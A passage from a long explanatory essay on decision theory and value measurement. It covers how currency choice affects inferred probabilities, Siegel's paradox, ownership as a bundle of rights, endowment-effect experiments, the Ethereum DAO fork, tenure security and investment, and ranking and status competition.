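The same effect can distort measurements of someone's beliefs about a rule change. Suppose a saver who cares about goods thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will multiply all balances and prices by ten. We offer the saver bets on and against the reform, each paying 100 of whatever the country then calls crowns. If the reform happens, the prize will buy a tenth as much, so the saver values a bet on the reform at a tenth of a bet against it. Someone who assumed that a crown had constant value would infer that the saver gave the reform a probability of 1/11, or about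 9%. Paying the bets in baskets of goods would give the correct 50%.

### Why preferences do not fix probabilities

The dollar-yen agent has two sets of probabilities because there are two obvious units. In fact, infinitely many other sets would fit the same choices. Baccelli gives a short proof. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, let f(s) be the prize that act f gives in that state, and let u be a utility function that is the same in every state. Suppose that no state has probability zero. Choose any other positive probabilities q(s) that add up to 1, and define a new utility for each state:

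uₛ(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x).

Then

Σ q(s) × uₛ(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

because q(s) cancels. Every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so the two descriptions imply the same preferences. The new one has state-dependent utility, which means that the same prize can have different values in different states.

For the dollar-yen agent, replacing the probabilities of 1/3 with 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37 multiplies the utility of a dollar by 37/45, 37/36 and 37/30 in the respective states. These factors are in the ratio 100 : 125 : 150, so the new utility of a dollar is proportional to the yen it will buy. An agent with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would make all the same choices if it cared 98 times as much about a dollar in either of the last two states as in the first.

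Preferences still show which states the agent ignores. If the agent never cares what an act pays in some state, every description of the agent's preferences must assign that state zero probability or treat all prizes in it as equally valuable. So the agent may ignore a state but still think it possible. A saver would pay nothing for a bet that pays 100 notes only if nobody accepts notes any more, however likely they thought that was.

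Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, is often said to give a unique probability. It does so by relying on constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state, such as "I get one dollar whatever happens". An agent's choices between constant acts show how they rank outcomes, and Savage's axioms require that ranking to be the same within each state. The axioms also require the agent to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. Someone who would rather win a small sum on rain than on sunshine must also prefer to bet on rain when the sum is large.

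These axioms do not ensure that a dollar has the same value in every state. The dollar-yen agent satisfies them if all the prizes are in dollars, since two dollars are better than one at every exchange rate, and likewise if all the prizes are in yen. If the outcomes include both currencies, the requirement of a fixed ranking fails, because a dollar is better than 121 yen when the rate is 125 and worse when it is 100. To apply Savage's theorem, a theorist has to choose which currency to treat as constant, and that choice determines the probability. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply.

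Money is a particularly poor choice for a prize of constant value. A crown's value to someone depends on prices, on whether shops accept it and on the law, all of which can vary between states. A basket of goods avoids some of these problems, but an umbrella is worth more in the rain and medicine is worth more to someone who is ill. The remedy is to describe the outcome more fully. "Dry, healthy and well fed" might have the same value in every state, but a bookmaker cannot offer it as a payout.

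Frank Ramsey, writing before Savage, tried to start from an event that the agent does not care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral. A coin toss is a natural candidate. If someone is indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails, and the coin does not affect the prize's value, then heads has probability ½. Baccelli objects that this indifference cannot establish that the coin leaves the value unaffected, so Ramsey has to assume it, much as Savage does. The assumption is reasonable for a coin but not for the exchange rate. To find the probability that a dollar will be worth 100 yen, we would compare winning a dollar if the coin lands heads with winning a dollar if the rate is 100, and the second dollar may be worth more or less than the first.

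### Siegel's paradox

In 1972 the economist Jeremy Siegel described a puzzle about two people who agree on the probabilities but measure their gains in different currencies. Suppose an American and a German can exchange one dollar for one Deutschmark today. Tomorrow a mark will be worth either two dollars or half a dollar, with equal probability. If the American buys a mark today and sells it tomorrow, the expected return is

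½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25 dollars,

a gain of 25%. The German who sold the mark now has a dollar, which will be worth half a mark or two marks, and so expects to have 1.25 marks. Sinn (1989), in *Expected Utility and the Siegel Paradox*, points out that one of them is bound to lose whenever the other gains. Each still expects a profit because, measured in their own currency, the possible gain is a whole unit and the possible loss is only half of one.

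The profit disappears if inflation drives the exchange rate and both people care about goods. Edlin (2002), in *Forward Discount Bias, Nalebuff's Envelope Puzzle, and the Siegel Paradox*, supposes that prices will double in one of the two countries, each equally likely, and that the exchange rate will move to match. If a basket of goods costs one dollar or one mark today, the American's choices are as follows.

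| | Baskets if American prices double | Baskets if German prices double | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dollar | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Exchange it for a mark | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the American ends up with two dollars, each dollar buys half a basket. When they end up with half a dollar, that half-dollar buys as much as it would today. The 25% gain comes from counting dollars in these two states as if they were worth the same.

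Edlin compares this error to a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Someone given an envelope at random may call its contents X and reason that the other holds 2X or X/2 with equal probability, for an average of 1.25X. But X stands for the smaller sum when switching doubles it and the larger sum when switching halves it. If the sums are 100 and 200, switching is equally likely to gain or lose 100, so the expected gain is zero.

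However, some of the expected gain can be real. To show this, Edlin describes an economy without money in which people hold American and German wine. Most people get twice as much utility from whichever wine is in fashion when they drink it. Each wine is equally likely to be in fashion tomorrow, so people trade the wines one for one today, but tomorrow a fashionable bottle will be worth two of the other kind. A few loyal Americans value an American bottle ten times as much as a German one, whatever the fashion, and a few loyal Germans have the opposite preference.

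A loyal American can exchange an American bottle for a German one today and exchange it back tomorrow. They will end up with either two American bottles or half a bottle, an average of 1.25, and every bottle gives them the same utility. A loyal German can make the same gain in German wine. Each is counting wine they will drink, so neither is confusing nominal and real values. People who follow fashion are willing to take the other side of these trades because, today, the two wines have the same chance of being in fashion.

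The American who calculated a gain in dollars may be in a similar position. Edlin notes that the dollar is a sensible measure for someone who plans to buy things that are not traded between countries, such as haircuts, if the dollar prices of those things stay about the same while the exchange rate moves. Whether the 25% gain is an illusion therefore depends on why the rate changes and what the person will buy.

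Real gains can also change today's price. If many loyal Germans want American wine and few people can supply it, the Germans bid up its price. In one of Edlin's examples, they pay five German bottles for four American ones. A German bottle then buys 0.8 of an American bottle, which returns 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 German bottle on average, so the trade no longer has an expected gain.

Someone who dislikes risk might refuse the trade anyway. Sinn considers speculators who consume only goods from their own country, at constant prices. Whether they would stake everything they own depends on their relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as wealth increases. It is 1 for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, the function Bernoulli favoured. With exchange rates of 2 and ½, this person is indifferent between staking everything and staking nothing, since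 ½ log 2 + ½ log ½ = 0. Speculators with lower risk aversion would stake everything, and those with higher risk aversion would not.

Sinn adds that even a very cautious person should find some small stake attractive. If the person with logarithmic utility stakes half their wealth, they will end up with either 1.5 or 0.75 times their original wealth, a gamble they value as much as a certain gain of about 6%. Sinn still found it puzzling that most people do not speculate in currencies at all, although trading costs may explain this for those with little to invest.

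Mallahi-Karai and Safari (2018), in *Future Exchange Rates and Siegel's Paradox*, look for a single rate that can stand for two equally likely future rates, e₁ and e₂, without favouring either currency. They impose three conditions. The order of the two rates must not matter. If redenominating a currency multiplies both rates by some factor, the summary rate must change by the same factor. Inverting both rates, for example from dollars per mark to marks per dollar, must also invert the summary rate. Only the geometric mean, √(e₁e₂), satisfies all three. For rates of 2 and ½ it is 1, so neither side appears to gain.

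With three or more possible rates, the conditions no longer give a single answer. For 100, 125 and 150 yen to the dollar, the geometric mean is about 123.31 and the median is 125, and both methods satisfy the conditions. Neither gives 121.62, the rate at which the dollar-yen agent would trade. This does not show that the agent is wrong, because the condition about reciprocals treats the two currencies alike, and an agent who will spend their money in one country has a reason to treat them differently.

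### When a cautious choice depends on the currency

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. An agent following the minimax rule finds the largest loss each act could bring and chooses the act for which that loss is smallest. In 2013, Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld showed that this choice can depend on the currency in which the agent measures losses.

The example has two acts, a and b, and two states. One unit of currency C₂ is worth half a unit of currency C₁ in the first state and two units in the second. The table lists each loss in both currencies.

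| Act | State 1, in C₁ | State 2, in C₁ | State 1, in C₂ | State 2, in C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In C₁, the worst loss is 2 for a and 1 for b, so the minimax choice is b. In C₂, the worst loss is 1 for a and 2 for b, so the minimax choice is a. The agent loses the same wealth in each case, and only the unit has changed. A redenomination would not change the choice, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor.

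An agent who minimises expected loss can avoid the reversal by adjusting the probabilities along with the currency. Suppose both states have probability ½ when the agent counts in C₁. The expected losses are 1.25 for a and 1 for b, so b is better. The same preferences expressed in C₂ imply probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, by the method used for the yen. The expected losses become 1 for a and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 for b, so b is still better. A minimax agent has no probabilities to adjust, so they must decide which currency measures what they care about before applying the rule.

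The related rule of minimax regret does not help. An act's regret in a state is its loss minus the smallest loss available to the agent in that state. In C₁ the largest regret is 1 for a and 0.5 for b, and in C₂ these figures are reversed.

### Ways to recover the agent's beliefs

In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed that, if bets cannot separate beliefs from values, we also use the preferences the agent would have if the states had certain stated probabilities. For example, we could ask the dollar-yen agent to suppose that each exchange rate has probability 1/3, and then to choose between a dollar if the rate is 100 and a dollar if it is 150. An agent for whom dollars have constant value would be indifferent, while one for whom yen have constant value would prefer the second bet, and would be indifferent only if the first paid $1.50. Once we know from the answers how the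 value of a dollar varies between states, we can work out the agent's own probabilities from its ordinary bets.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a similar method in 1990, using an imaginary auxiliary experiment that determines both the state and the prize. Suppose the roll of a die will set the exchange rate at 100 or 150, with equal chances. One option gives the agent a dollar if the rate is 100, and the other gives them a dollar if it is 150. Since the chances are stipulated to be equal, a preference between the options must come from a difference in what the dollar is worth at the two rates.

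Both methods use choices that nobody can actually offer, because dice do not set exchange rates. The theorist must therefore rely on what the agent says they would do. Baccelli notes that this gives up the aim of deriving beliefs from observed choices alone, which was the attraction of Savage's approach. The agent must also imagine the case correctly. Someone told that a die will set the value of the yen may picture a country in financial chaos, where a dollar would be worth more to them than in any state they really expect.

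Jacques Drèze suggested observing agents who can influence which state occurs. Suppose an official will receive a fixed salary in dollars and can make a rate of either 100 or 150 yen to the dollar more likely. If dollars have constant value for the official, the salary gives them no reason to favour either rate. If yen have constant value, it gives them a reason to favour 150. Unlike their bets, the official's efforts can therefore reveal which currency has constant value for them. Baccelli shows that observing such efforts can completely identify the agent's probabilities, but only under strong assumptions, including that every way of influencing the outcome is equally burdensome to the agent. An observer who assumed that only the salary mattered would also misread an official who favoured 150 to help exporters.

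According to Baccelli, many decision theorists have thought beliefs can be recovered from choices only when the agent has such influence. Baccelli argues that some agents without influence also reveal their beliefs, if they do not maximise expected utility. One example is an agent who follows maxmin expected utility. This agent considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility.

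To see why several distributions help, suppose that a rival description multiplies the value of prizes in state s by w(s). To leave the value of every act unchanged, it must replace each probability p(s) with p(s)/w(s), and the new probabilities must add up to 1:

Σ p(s)/w(s) = 1.

With three states and one probability distribution, this is one equation with three unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Three distributions give three equations. If none of the distributions is a combination of the others, the only solution is w(s) = 1 in every state, so no rival description is possible. In one of Baccelli's examples, the distributions are (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). The second is the average of the other two and adds no new equation, so a rival description still exists.

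In the minimax example, the agent's choice depends on the currency, so an observer who sees the agent choose a over b can tell that the agent is not counting in C₁. An agent who maximises expected utility makes the same choice in either currency, so an observer cannot tell from the choice which one the agent is using.

Baccelli does not think this rescues the original project. The argument assumes that a prize's value in a given state does not depend on which act produced it, and observing choices cannot verify this. The distributions recovered from a maxmin agent may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as beliefs. The probabilities remain unidentified for agents who follow expected utility theory, which many philosophers take as the standard of rationality.

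Philosophers also disagree about whether there is any fact beyond the preferences to identify. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivism with realism. Constructivists hold that probabilities are only a way of representing a pattern of preferences, so the dollar and yen descriptions state the same facts, like a distance in miles and in kilometres. Realists hold that an agent has degrees of belief that help to cause the preferences, so at most one of the descriptions can be right about those degrees of belief.

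The paper defends a form of realism that still allows some descriptions to be equivalent. For example, multiplying all of an agent's probabilities by ten changes only the scale, since equally likely events still get equal numbers. Switching from dollars to yen, however, changes the relative probabilities. The three exchange rates are equally likely in the dollar description, but 100 is the most likely in the yen description. A realist of this kind must therefore accept that two agents could make identical choices and disagree about which rate to expect.

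Observing how the agents learn would not distinguish them either. Suppose news rules out a rate of 150. The dollar probabilities become ½ and ½, and the yen probabilities become 5/9 and 4/9. The personal exchange rate falls to about 111.11 yen under both descriptions, so the agents still make the same trades. But if asked for a forecast, one would say the two remaining rates were equally likely, and the other would say 100 was more likely than 125.

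## Ownership as a bundle of rights that can be rearranged

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, and two people who each own ten hectares may have very different bundles. One may be free to build and to keep walkers out, while the other may not be allowed to do either. Savers can count their crowns or yen, whatever the money turns out to be worth, but a count of hectares leaves out what the owner may do with the land. A government can also take rights out of the bundle, or give them to someone else, without changing the registered owner.

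### What an owner has

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published the standard analysis of these rights in 1913, and the Ames Foundation's *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property* reprints the main passages. Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal relations. Each relation holds between two people, so when one person has a legal position, the other has a matching one.

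| What the owner has | Example | What the other person has |
|---|---|---|
| Right, or claim | A neighbour must stay off the land | Duty |
| Privilege | The owner may walk on the land | No right that the owner stay off |
| Power | The owner can transfer the land to a buyer | Liability to have their legal position changed |
| Immunity | A neighbour cannot transfer the land to anyone | Disability, or lack of power |

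An owner can have some of the four without the others. If a court authorises a sheriff to sell the land to pay the owner's debts, the owner loses an immunity but may still walk there until the sale. An owner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain buyer no longer has the privilege of doing so, but still has the power, because the sale would change who owns the land.

A. M. Honoré's essay "Ownership" (1961) lists eleven "incidents" that make up full ownership in modern legal systems. An owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it, take the income from it, and sell, consume or destroy it. Other people cannot normally take it away, the owner can leave it to heirs, and ownership has no end date. The owner must not use it to harm others and can lose it for unpaid debts. When a lesser interest such as a lease runs out, the rights it covered return to the owner. Honoré thought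 someone could own a thing without having all eleven. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, philosophers still disagree about which entitlements are essential.

Rearranging the bundle can also destroy part of it. Grey's *The Disintegration of Property* describes a landowner, A, who can leave a plot idle even though developing it would bring in a good income. A then puts the plot in trust, with B managing it for the benefit of C. None of the three can now leave the land idle, because B has to manage it for C's benefit and C does not manage it.

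### Keeping the title and losing the rights

Suppose someone owns two hectares at the edge of a village. Grazing the land is worth 40 to them. Keeping walkers out adds 10 for peace and quiet, and building a house adds 50. If walkers could cross the land, the house would add only 30. The government is considering a ban on building, a right for walkers to cross, or both. The owner would keep the title in every case.

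| Rules | Fixed-rule (hectares) | Rule-in-force (hectares) | Derived (value to the owner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| No building | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Walkers may cross | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| No building, and walkers may cross | 2 | 2 | 40 |

An agent who wants as many hectares as possible in their own name would lose nothing under any of these rules. They would accept both restrictions in exchange for another tenth of a hectare. On the derived reading that would be a bad trade, since the land would lose 60% of its value and grow by only 5%.

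The fixed-rule column assumes that today's rules define ownership by title. If they instead define it as holding every right an owner has today, the restricted plot no longer qualifies and the count falls to zero. An agent who finds zero too harsh could count the plot as partly owned, but would then need to specify how much each right contributes.

The owner's valuations don't settle how much of the ownership each right accounts for. If the building ban comes first, it lowers the owner's valuation of the land by 50, and letting walkers in then lowers it by another 10. If the walkers come first, they lower it by 30, and the ban then lowers it by another 30. The total is 60 either way, but the share due to each right depends on the order, much as the effect of a Bulgarian's wages on their balance depended on whether the country had already adopted the euro. Someone with both rights clearly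 has more than someone with one, but whether a right to build is more ownership than a right to exclude depends on what the owner wants to do with the land.

Treating ownership as authority over things might seem to avoid weighing separate rights, but authority can also be divided. Jeremy Waldron's encyclopedia article on property describes private property as a system that gives particular people the authority to decide what happens to particular things. "How much I own" might then mean how many things I have the final say over. This works well for a mug, but the owner of the two hectares would have the final say over grazing and selling but not over building.

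"Walkers may cross" is also an incomplete description of the new rule. The rule ends the walkers' duty to stay off, which in Hohfeld's terms gives them a privilege. But Hohfeld warned that a privilege does not by itself oblige anyone else to accommodate it. Unless the law also forbids obstruction, the owner may put up a fence that keeps the walkers out.

The owner had an immunity against neighbours imposing these rules, but not against the legislature doing so. In that sense, today's rules already included a liability to lose the right to build. As with the debts in *Knox v. Lee*, an agent on the fixed-rule reading has to decide whether "today's rules" include the legislature's power to change them.

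### Whether people value owning as such

On the derived reading, a title with no rights attached is worthless. But some people may want to own things for the sake of owning them. Experiments with coffee mugs seem most relevant here.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler divided 77 Canadian students at random into three groups. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. Buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug with their own money. Choosers received no mug and said whether they would rather have a mug or each amount in cash. The researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students at another university and left the price tags on the mugs.

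| Group | Median value, first experiment | Median value, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | $2.87 | $2.00 |

The comparison between sellers and buyers is hard to interpret, because a seller starts out richer by one mug and a buyer has to spend cash. Sellers and choosers had the same options. At $5, for example, members of both groups could go home with either a mug or $5, and paid nothing. The only difference was that the experimenters had already given the sellers a mug and told them it was theirs. The typical seller kept the mug, while the typical chooser took the money.

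The researchers called this the endowment effect and attributed it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Sellers see giving up the mug as a loss, while choosers see both the mug and the cash as gains. The effect disappeared when people traded tokens redeemable for a fixed sum of money. In four experiments, the number of token trades was 91% of what standard theory predicts, compared with 31% for goods such as mugs and pens. The researchers note that nobody feels a loss when they swap a $5 bill for $6. People seem to treat tokens as the derived reading would suggest, purely as a way to get something else.

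Loss aversion is different from a wish to be an owner. Choosers who take the mug will own it as fully as sellers who keep it, so anyone who valued owning a mug for its own sake should ask for more in both groups. The gap between the groups suggests at most that people want to keep what they already own. A utility function over final holdings alone cannot represent that preference, because the preference also depends on what the person owned at the start.

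The endowment effect may not depend on ownership. In a footnote, Kahneman and colleagues report an impression from informal pilot studies that the effect was more consistent when participants physically received the object, and weaker when they got only a right to receive it later. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?*, point out that sellers in such studies usually hold the good and are told they own it, whereas neither is true of buyers. Touch could therefore explain part of the difference between sellers' and buyers' prices.

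In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap* (2005), Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler raised the more basic objection that participants may misunderstand the task. People who are used to haggling might ask for more than their true minimum, even when doing so can only lose them a good sale. Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken against such mistakes. The gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when they used all of these precautions, and came back when they used the procedures of studies that had reported a gap.

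Kahneman and colleagues had also tried to rule out misunderstanding. Their participants traded tokens sensibly under the same rules, and a gap remained when the experimenters drew the price at random, so that nobody could influence it by exaggerating. Later studies suggest that Plott and Zeiler's result is less general than it appeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment on the article, noted that the 2005 study had also collected data on lottery tickets, which still showed a gap under the full set of precautions. In their own experiments, they likewise found a persistent gap for lotteries but none for mugs. Plott and Zeiler replied that they had been challenging the evidence from ordinary goods, where the gap did depend on procedure. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not reproduce the original finding.

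Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch in which students could exchange goods without using prices. Of the students who had received a mug, 89% kept it when offered a chocolate bar instead. Only 10% of those who had received the chocolate swapped it for a mug. In a class that chose freely between the two, 56% took the mug.

*The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) reports a similar test with households in a long-running German survey. Each respondent received either a towel or a notebook at random and could exchange it at the end of the interview. If ownership made no difference and swapping were no trouble, about half should have exchanged, since chance would have given half of them the item they liked less. Only 32% did. However, loss-averse respondents were no more likely than others to keep their item, which counts against the usual explanation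 that loss aversion causes the effect.

Fehr and Kübler also tested a theory that people measure losses from what they expected to have, rather than from what they had. Changing respondents' expectations about the chance to exchange did not produce the predicted effect. One possible reason is that different people react differently. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* reports experiments with 607 people and then another 417, and argues that some people really give gains more weight than losses, so an average can hide opposite reactions.

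The reluctance to give things up is therefore probably real, but its size varies with circumstances. Ho and Nagler (2025), in *Does Altruism Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, found that even giving to charity beforehand reduces it. None of these studies tests whether anyone would pay for official ownership alone. An experimenter could test this by offering to sell official ownership of an object to people who already have full use of it and full protection against losing it.

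### One ledger becomes two

On the rule-in-force reading, an owner has whatever the current rules assign to them. In July 2016, two sets of rules were in force at once for holders of a digital currency called ether.

Ethereum is a public ledger of who holds ether. Many computers keep copies of it, and it can run programs that hold and pay out money. One such program, The DAO, was an investment fund that had raised about $150 million. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares a flaw in the program to a cash machine that hands over the money before updating the balance. In June 2016 an attacker repeatedly used the flaw to take about $60 million worth of ether. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* puts the amount at about 3.6 million ether and explains that a group of rescuers then used the same flaw to move another 8.1 million to safety.

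Most of the network agreed to reverse the theft. Ethereum's creator, Buterin (2016), announced in *Hard Fork Completed* that on 20 July new software had moved about 12 million ether, including the attacker's, into a recovery program. Under the plan Wilcke (2016) set out in *To fork or not to fork*, investors could withdraw one ether from it for every 100 DAO tokens they held. About 85% of miners, who run the computers that add entries to the ledger, adopted the change. Some people kept running the old rules, and their ledger, on which the attacker kept the money, became known as Ethereum Classic.

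The two ledgers were identical up to the change. As Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, everyone who held ether before it therefore had the same amount on both ledgers afterwards.

| Holder before the split | On Ethereum | On Ethereum Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 100 ether outside The DAO | 100 ether | 100 ether classic |
| Investor with 10,000 DAO tokens | 100 ether from the recovery program | No payment from the recovery program |
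| The attacker | None of the stolen ether | About 3.6 million ether classic |

By September the attacker's holding on the old ledger was worth only about $7 million (Morris, 2016, *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*).

Suppose someone with 100 ether had wanted "as much ether as possible under whatever rules are in force". After the split they might have 100 on the old ledger, 100 on the new one, or 200 in all. Each ledger continued the original and had rules that its own users followed. Size favours the new ledger, which had most of the miners and developers, while continuity of the rules favours the old one, which nobody had altered. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by supporters of the old ledger, states that "Ethereum Classic is Ethereum". Counting both would oddly mean that the split doubled everyone's wealth overnight.

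The fixed-rule reading does not settle the matter either. The DAO's terms stated that its code would override any description of it, so the supporters of Ethereum Classic argue in their history that the attacker broke no rule. But Hohfeld distinguished the physical ability to carry out an act from the legal power to change someone's rights and from the privilege of carrying out the act. A program that pays out on request establishes only the ability. Before the split, users also had a practice of deciding together which software to run. If that practice was part of the rules, reversing the theft followed the rules too.

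Someone on the derived reading could simply add up what the two holdings would buy. They needed to decide which was the real ether only if they had signed a contract that referred to it. If they had promised in May 2016 to pay 100 ether in August, the parties had to settle which ether was owed, as they would with a debt in the crown of a country that later splits in two.

The two holdings also carried different rights. Supporters of the old ledger wanted an immunity against anyone altering a balance for any reason, and the Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence promised a ledger free from "third party interference". Holders on the new ledger had learned that they were liable to have their balances changed if enough users agreed. Some might prefer this liability because it protects them against thieves. Buyers have not paid much for the immunity. By Sirer's account, Ethereum Classic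 is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum, though the price also reflects how many people build on each ledger.

### Planting trees on land that may be reassigned

A right can affect behaviour before anyone takes it away. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that only property could give people the security they need to plan their lives and a reason to work hard. As the legal philosopher J. W. Harris explains, Bentham concluded that governments should leave most property with its current owners, however they acquired it.

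The effect on investment is easy to calculate. Suppose an owner can spend 100 on fruit trees that will yield a single crop worth 150 in five years. Each year there is a probability h that the government will give the land to somebody else without compensation. Ignoring interest, the expected profit is

150 × (1 − h)⁵ − 100.

The expected profit from the trees is 50 if the title is secure, 16 if the annual risk of losing the land, h, is 5%, and −11 if h is 10%. The trees stop being worth planting when h reaches about 7.8%. Suppose the owner could instead spend 100 on vegetables that sell for 115 after a year. If h is 10%, the expected return is 0.9 × 115 = 103.5, so the vegetables are still worth planting. An insecure title therefore discourages slow investments more than quick ones, even if nobody ever loses their land.

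The calculation supports a narrower conclusion than Bentham's. If whoever received the land had to pay the planter the full value of the trees, the government could reassign land without discouraging planting. The probability of losing the land may also depend on what the owner does. Under the Homestead Act, settlers gained their land by building on it and farming it. If planting trees reduced the yearly risk from 10% to 2%, the expected profit would be 150 × 0.98⁵ − 100 ≈ 36, and the higher risk of losing unplanted land would be another reason to plant.

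The risk also has to be assessed separately for each right. A ban on building would leave the orchard as profitable as before, while a rule that let walkers pick the fruit could ruin it even if the owner kept the title. To decide whether to plant, the owner needs to estimate the probability of losing each right that the crop depends on, not only the title.

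## Rank, which depends on everyone else and on how they are scored

Unlike the size of an orchard, a school's rank depends on others, so a school can fall from first place to third without changing anything. As with the football clubs, its rank is one plus the number of schools in its comparison group with a better score. The rules set both the comparison group and the formula that turns measurements into scores.

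No scoring formula can improve the average rank in a fixed group if tied members get the average of the places they share. Without ties, the ranks in a group of n run from 1 to n and add up to n(n + 1)/2. In a league of 20 clubs, the total is 210 and the average is 10.5. If the league declared all 20 clubs joint first, each club's place would count as 10.5 and the total would still be 210.

A league of 20 clubs can create more high places by splitting into two divisions of ten. Two clubs then finish first and the average place becomes 5.5, though each division still has as many clubs in its bottom half as in its top half. Ranking people on more lists has a similar effect. Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, discusses Will Wilkinson's claim that people can avoid conflicts over position if the dimensions of status keep multiplying. With 20 lists, each of 20 people could come first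 on one. That would satisfy someone who cares only about their best list, but would do little for someone whose employer hires from a different list.

### Three schools and two formulas

Suppose a magazine ranks three schools on exam results and teaching, each marked out of 100. School A scores 90 and 60, B scores 80 and 75, and C scores 60 and 90. The magazine first gives exam results a weight of 0.7 and teaching 0.3, then changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

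| School | Exam results | Teaching | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Place | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 78.5 | 2 | 77 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 69 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

The order reverses although no school has changed. If w is the weight on exam results, the scores are 60 + 30w for A, 75 + 5w for B and 90 − 30w for C. A comes first when w is above 0.6, C when it is below about 0.43, and B in between. Each school could therefore find a weight that puts it first, but only B never comes last.

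Changing the comparison group can also change the order. Suppose the magazine weights the two measures equally but first rescales each one, so that the best school gets 100 and the worst gets 0. B comes first with 58.3, and A and C tie on 50. Now suppose another school, D, joins the list with scores of 20 and 60. D's exam score of 20 replaces C's 60 as the lowest, so C's rescaled exam mark rises from 0 to 57.1. C now comes first with an overall score of 78.6, ahead of B on 67.9, although D comes last.

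A's governors might have wanted first place under the old weights (the fixed-rule reading), first place under whatever weights the magazine uses (the rule-in-force reading), or the applicants that first place attracts (the derived reading). The other schools' efforts now matter on all three readings.

### The cost of keeping one's place

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how much of them other people have. Xiao (2024) quotes his summary of the problem: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

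Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, turned this into a game. Each person knows their own income and the distribution of incomes, and divides their money between a visible good, such as a car, and everything else. Truyts (2008), in *Social status in economic theory*, sets out the details. A person's status is

S = γ × (share who spend no more on the visible good) + (1 − γ) × (share who spend less) + S₀,

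where γ is less than 1. An earlier version by the economist Robert Frank counted only the share who spend no more, so if everyone bought the same car, everyone would have the highest possible status. Giving some weight to the share who spend less makes it better to beat someone than to tie with them. The constant S₀ is the status of someone with nobody below them, and competition is harsher when it is small.

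Utility is V × S, where V is the private enjoyment a person gets from the two kinds of spending. In equilibrium, richer people spend more on the visible good, so ranks in spending match ranks in income. If the visible good costs 1 per unit, the amount x bought by someone with income m rises with income at the rate

x′(m) = V/(V₂ − V₁) × h(m)/(H(m) + S₀).

Here V₁ and V₂ are the extra enjoyment from one more unit of the visible good and of other things, H(m) is the share of people with incomes below m, and h(m) is the density of people at that income. Spending rises faster where incomes are crowded together, because a person can overtake many others there by spending a little more. The poorest person cannot fall in rank and so buys what they would have bought if rank didn't matter, which gives the equation its starting point.

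For example, suppose incomes are spread evenly from 1 to 2, S₀ is 1, and V is visible spending multiplied by other spending. If no one cared about status, everyone would spend half their income on each kind. Solving the equation gives the following results.

| Income | Visible spending, no competition | Visible spending, equilibrium | Utility, no competition | Utility, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
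| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.78 |

Everyone has the same rank in equilibrium as they would without competition, but everyone except the poorest person is worse off. Agreeing to stop competing would not be enough, because people could gain by breaking the agreement. If everyone else spent half their income on the visible good, someone with an income of 1.5 could raise their visible spending from 0.75 to 0.85, overtake a fifth of the population and increase their utility from 0.84 to 0.94.

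Hopkins and Kornienko found that, in this model, someone with a given low income is worse off in a more equal society because fewer people are below them. A redistribution that made society more equal would usually also raise the incomes of the poor, and *Which Inequality?* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2010) shows that people at a given low rank then gain. But *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (also by Hopkins and Kornienko) shows that the extra competition can leave people in the middle worse off even if their incomes rise.

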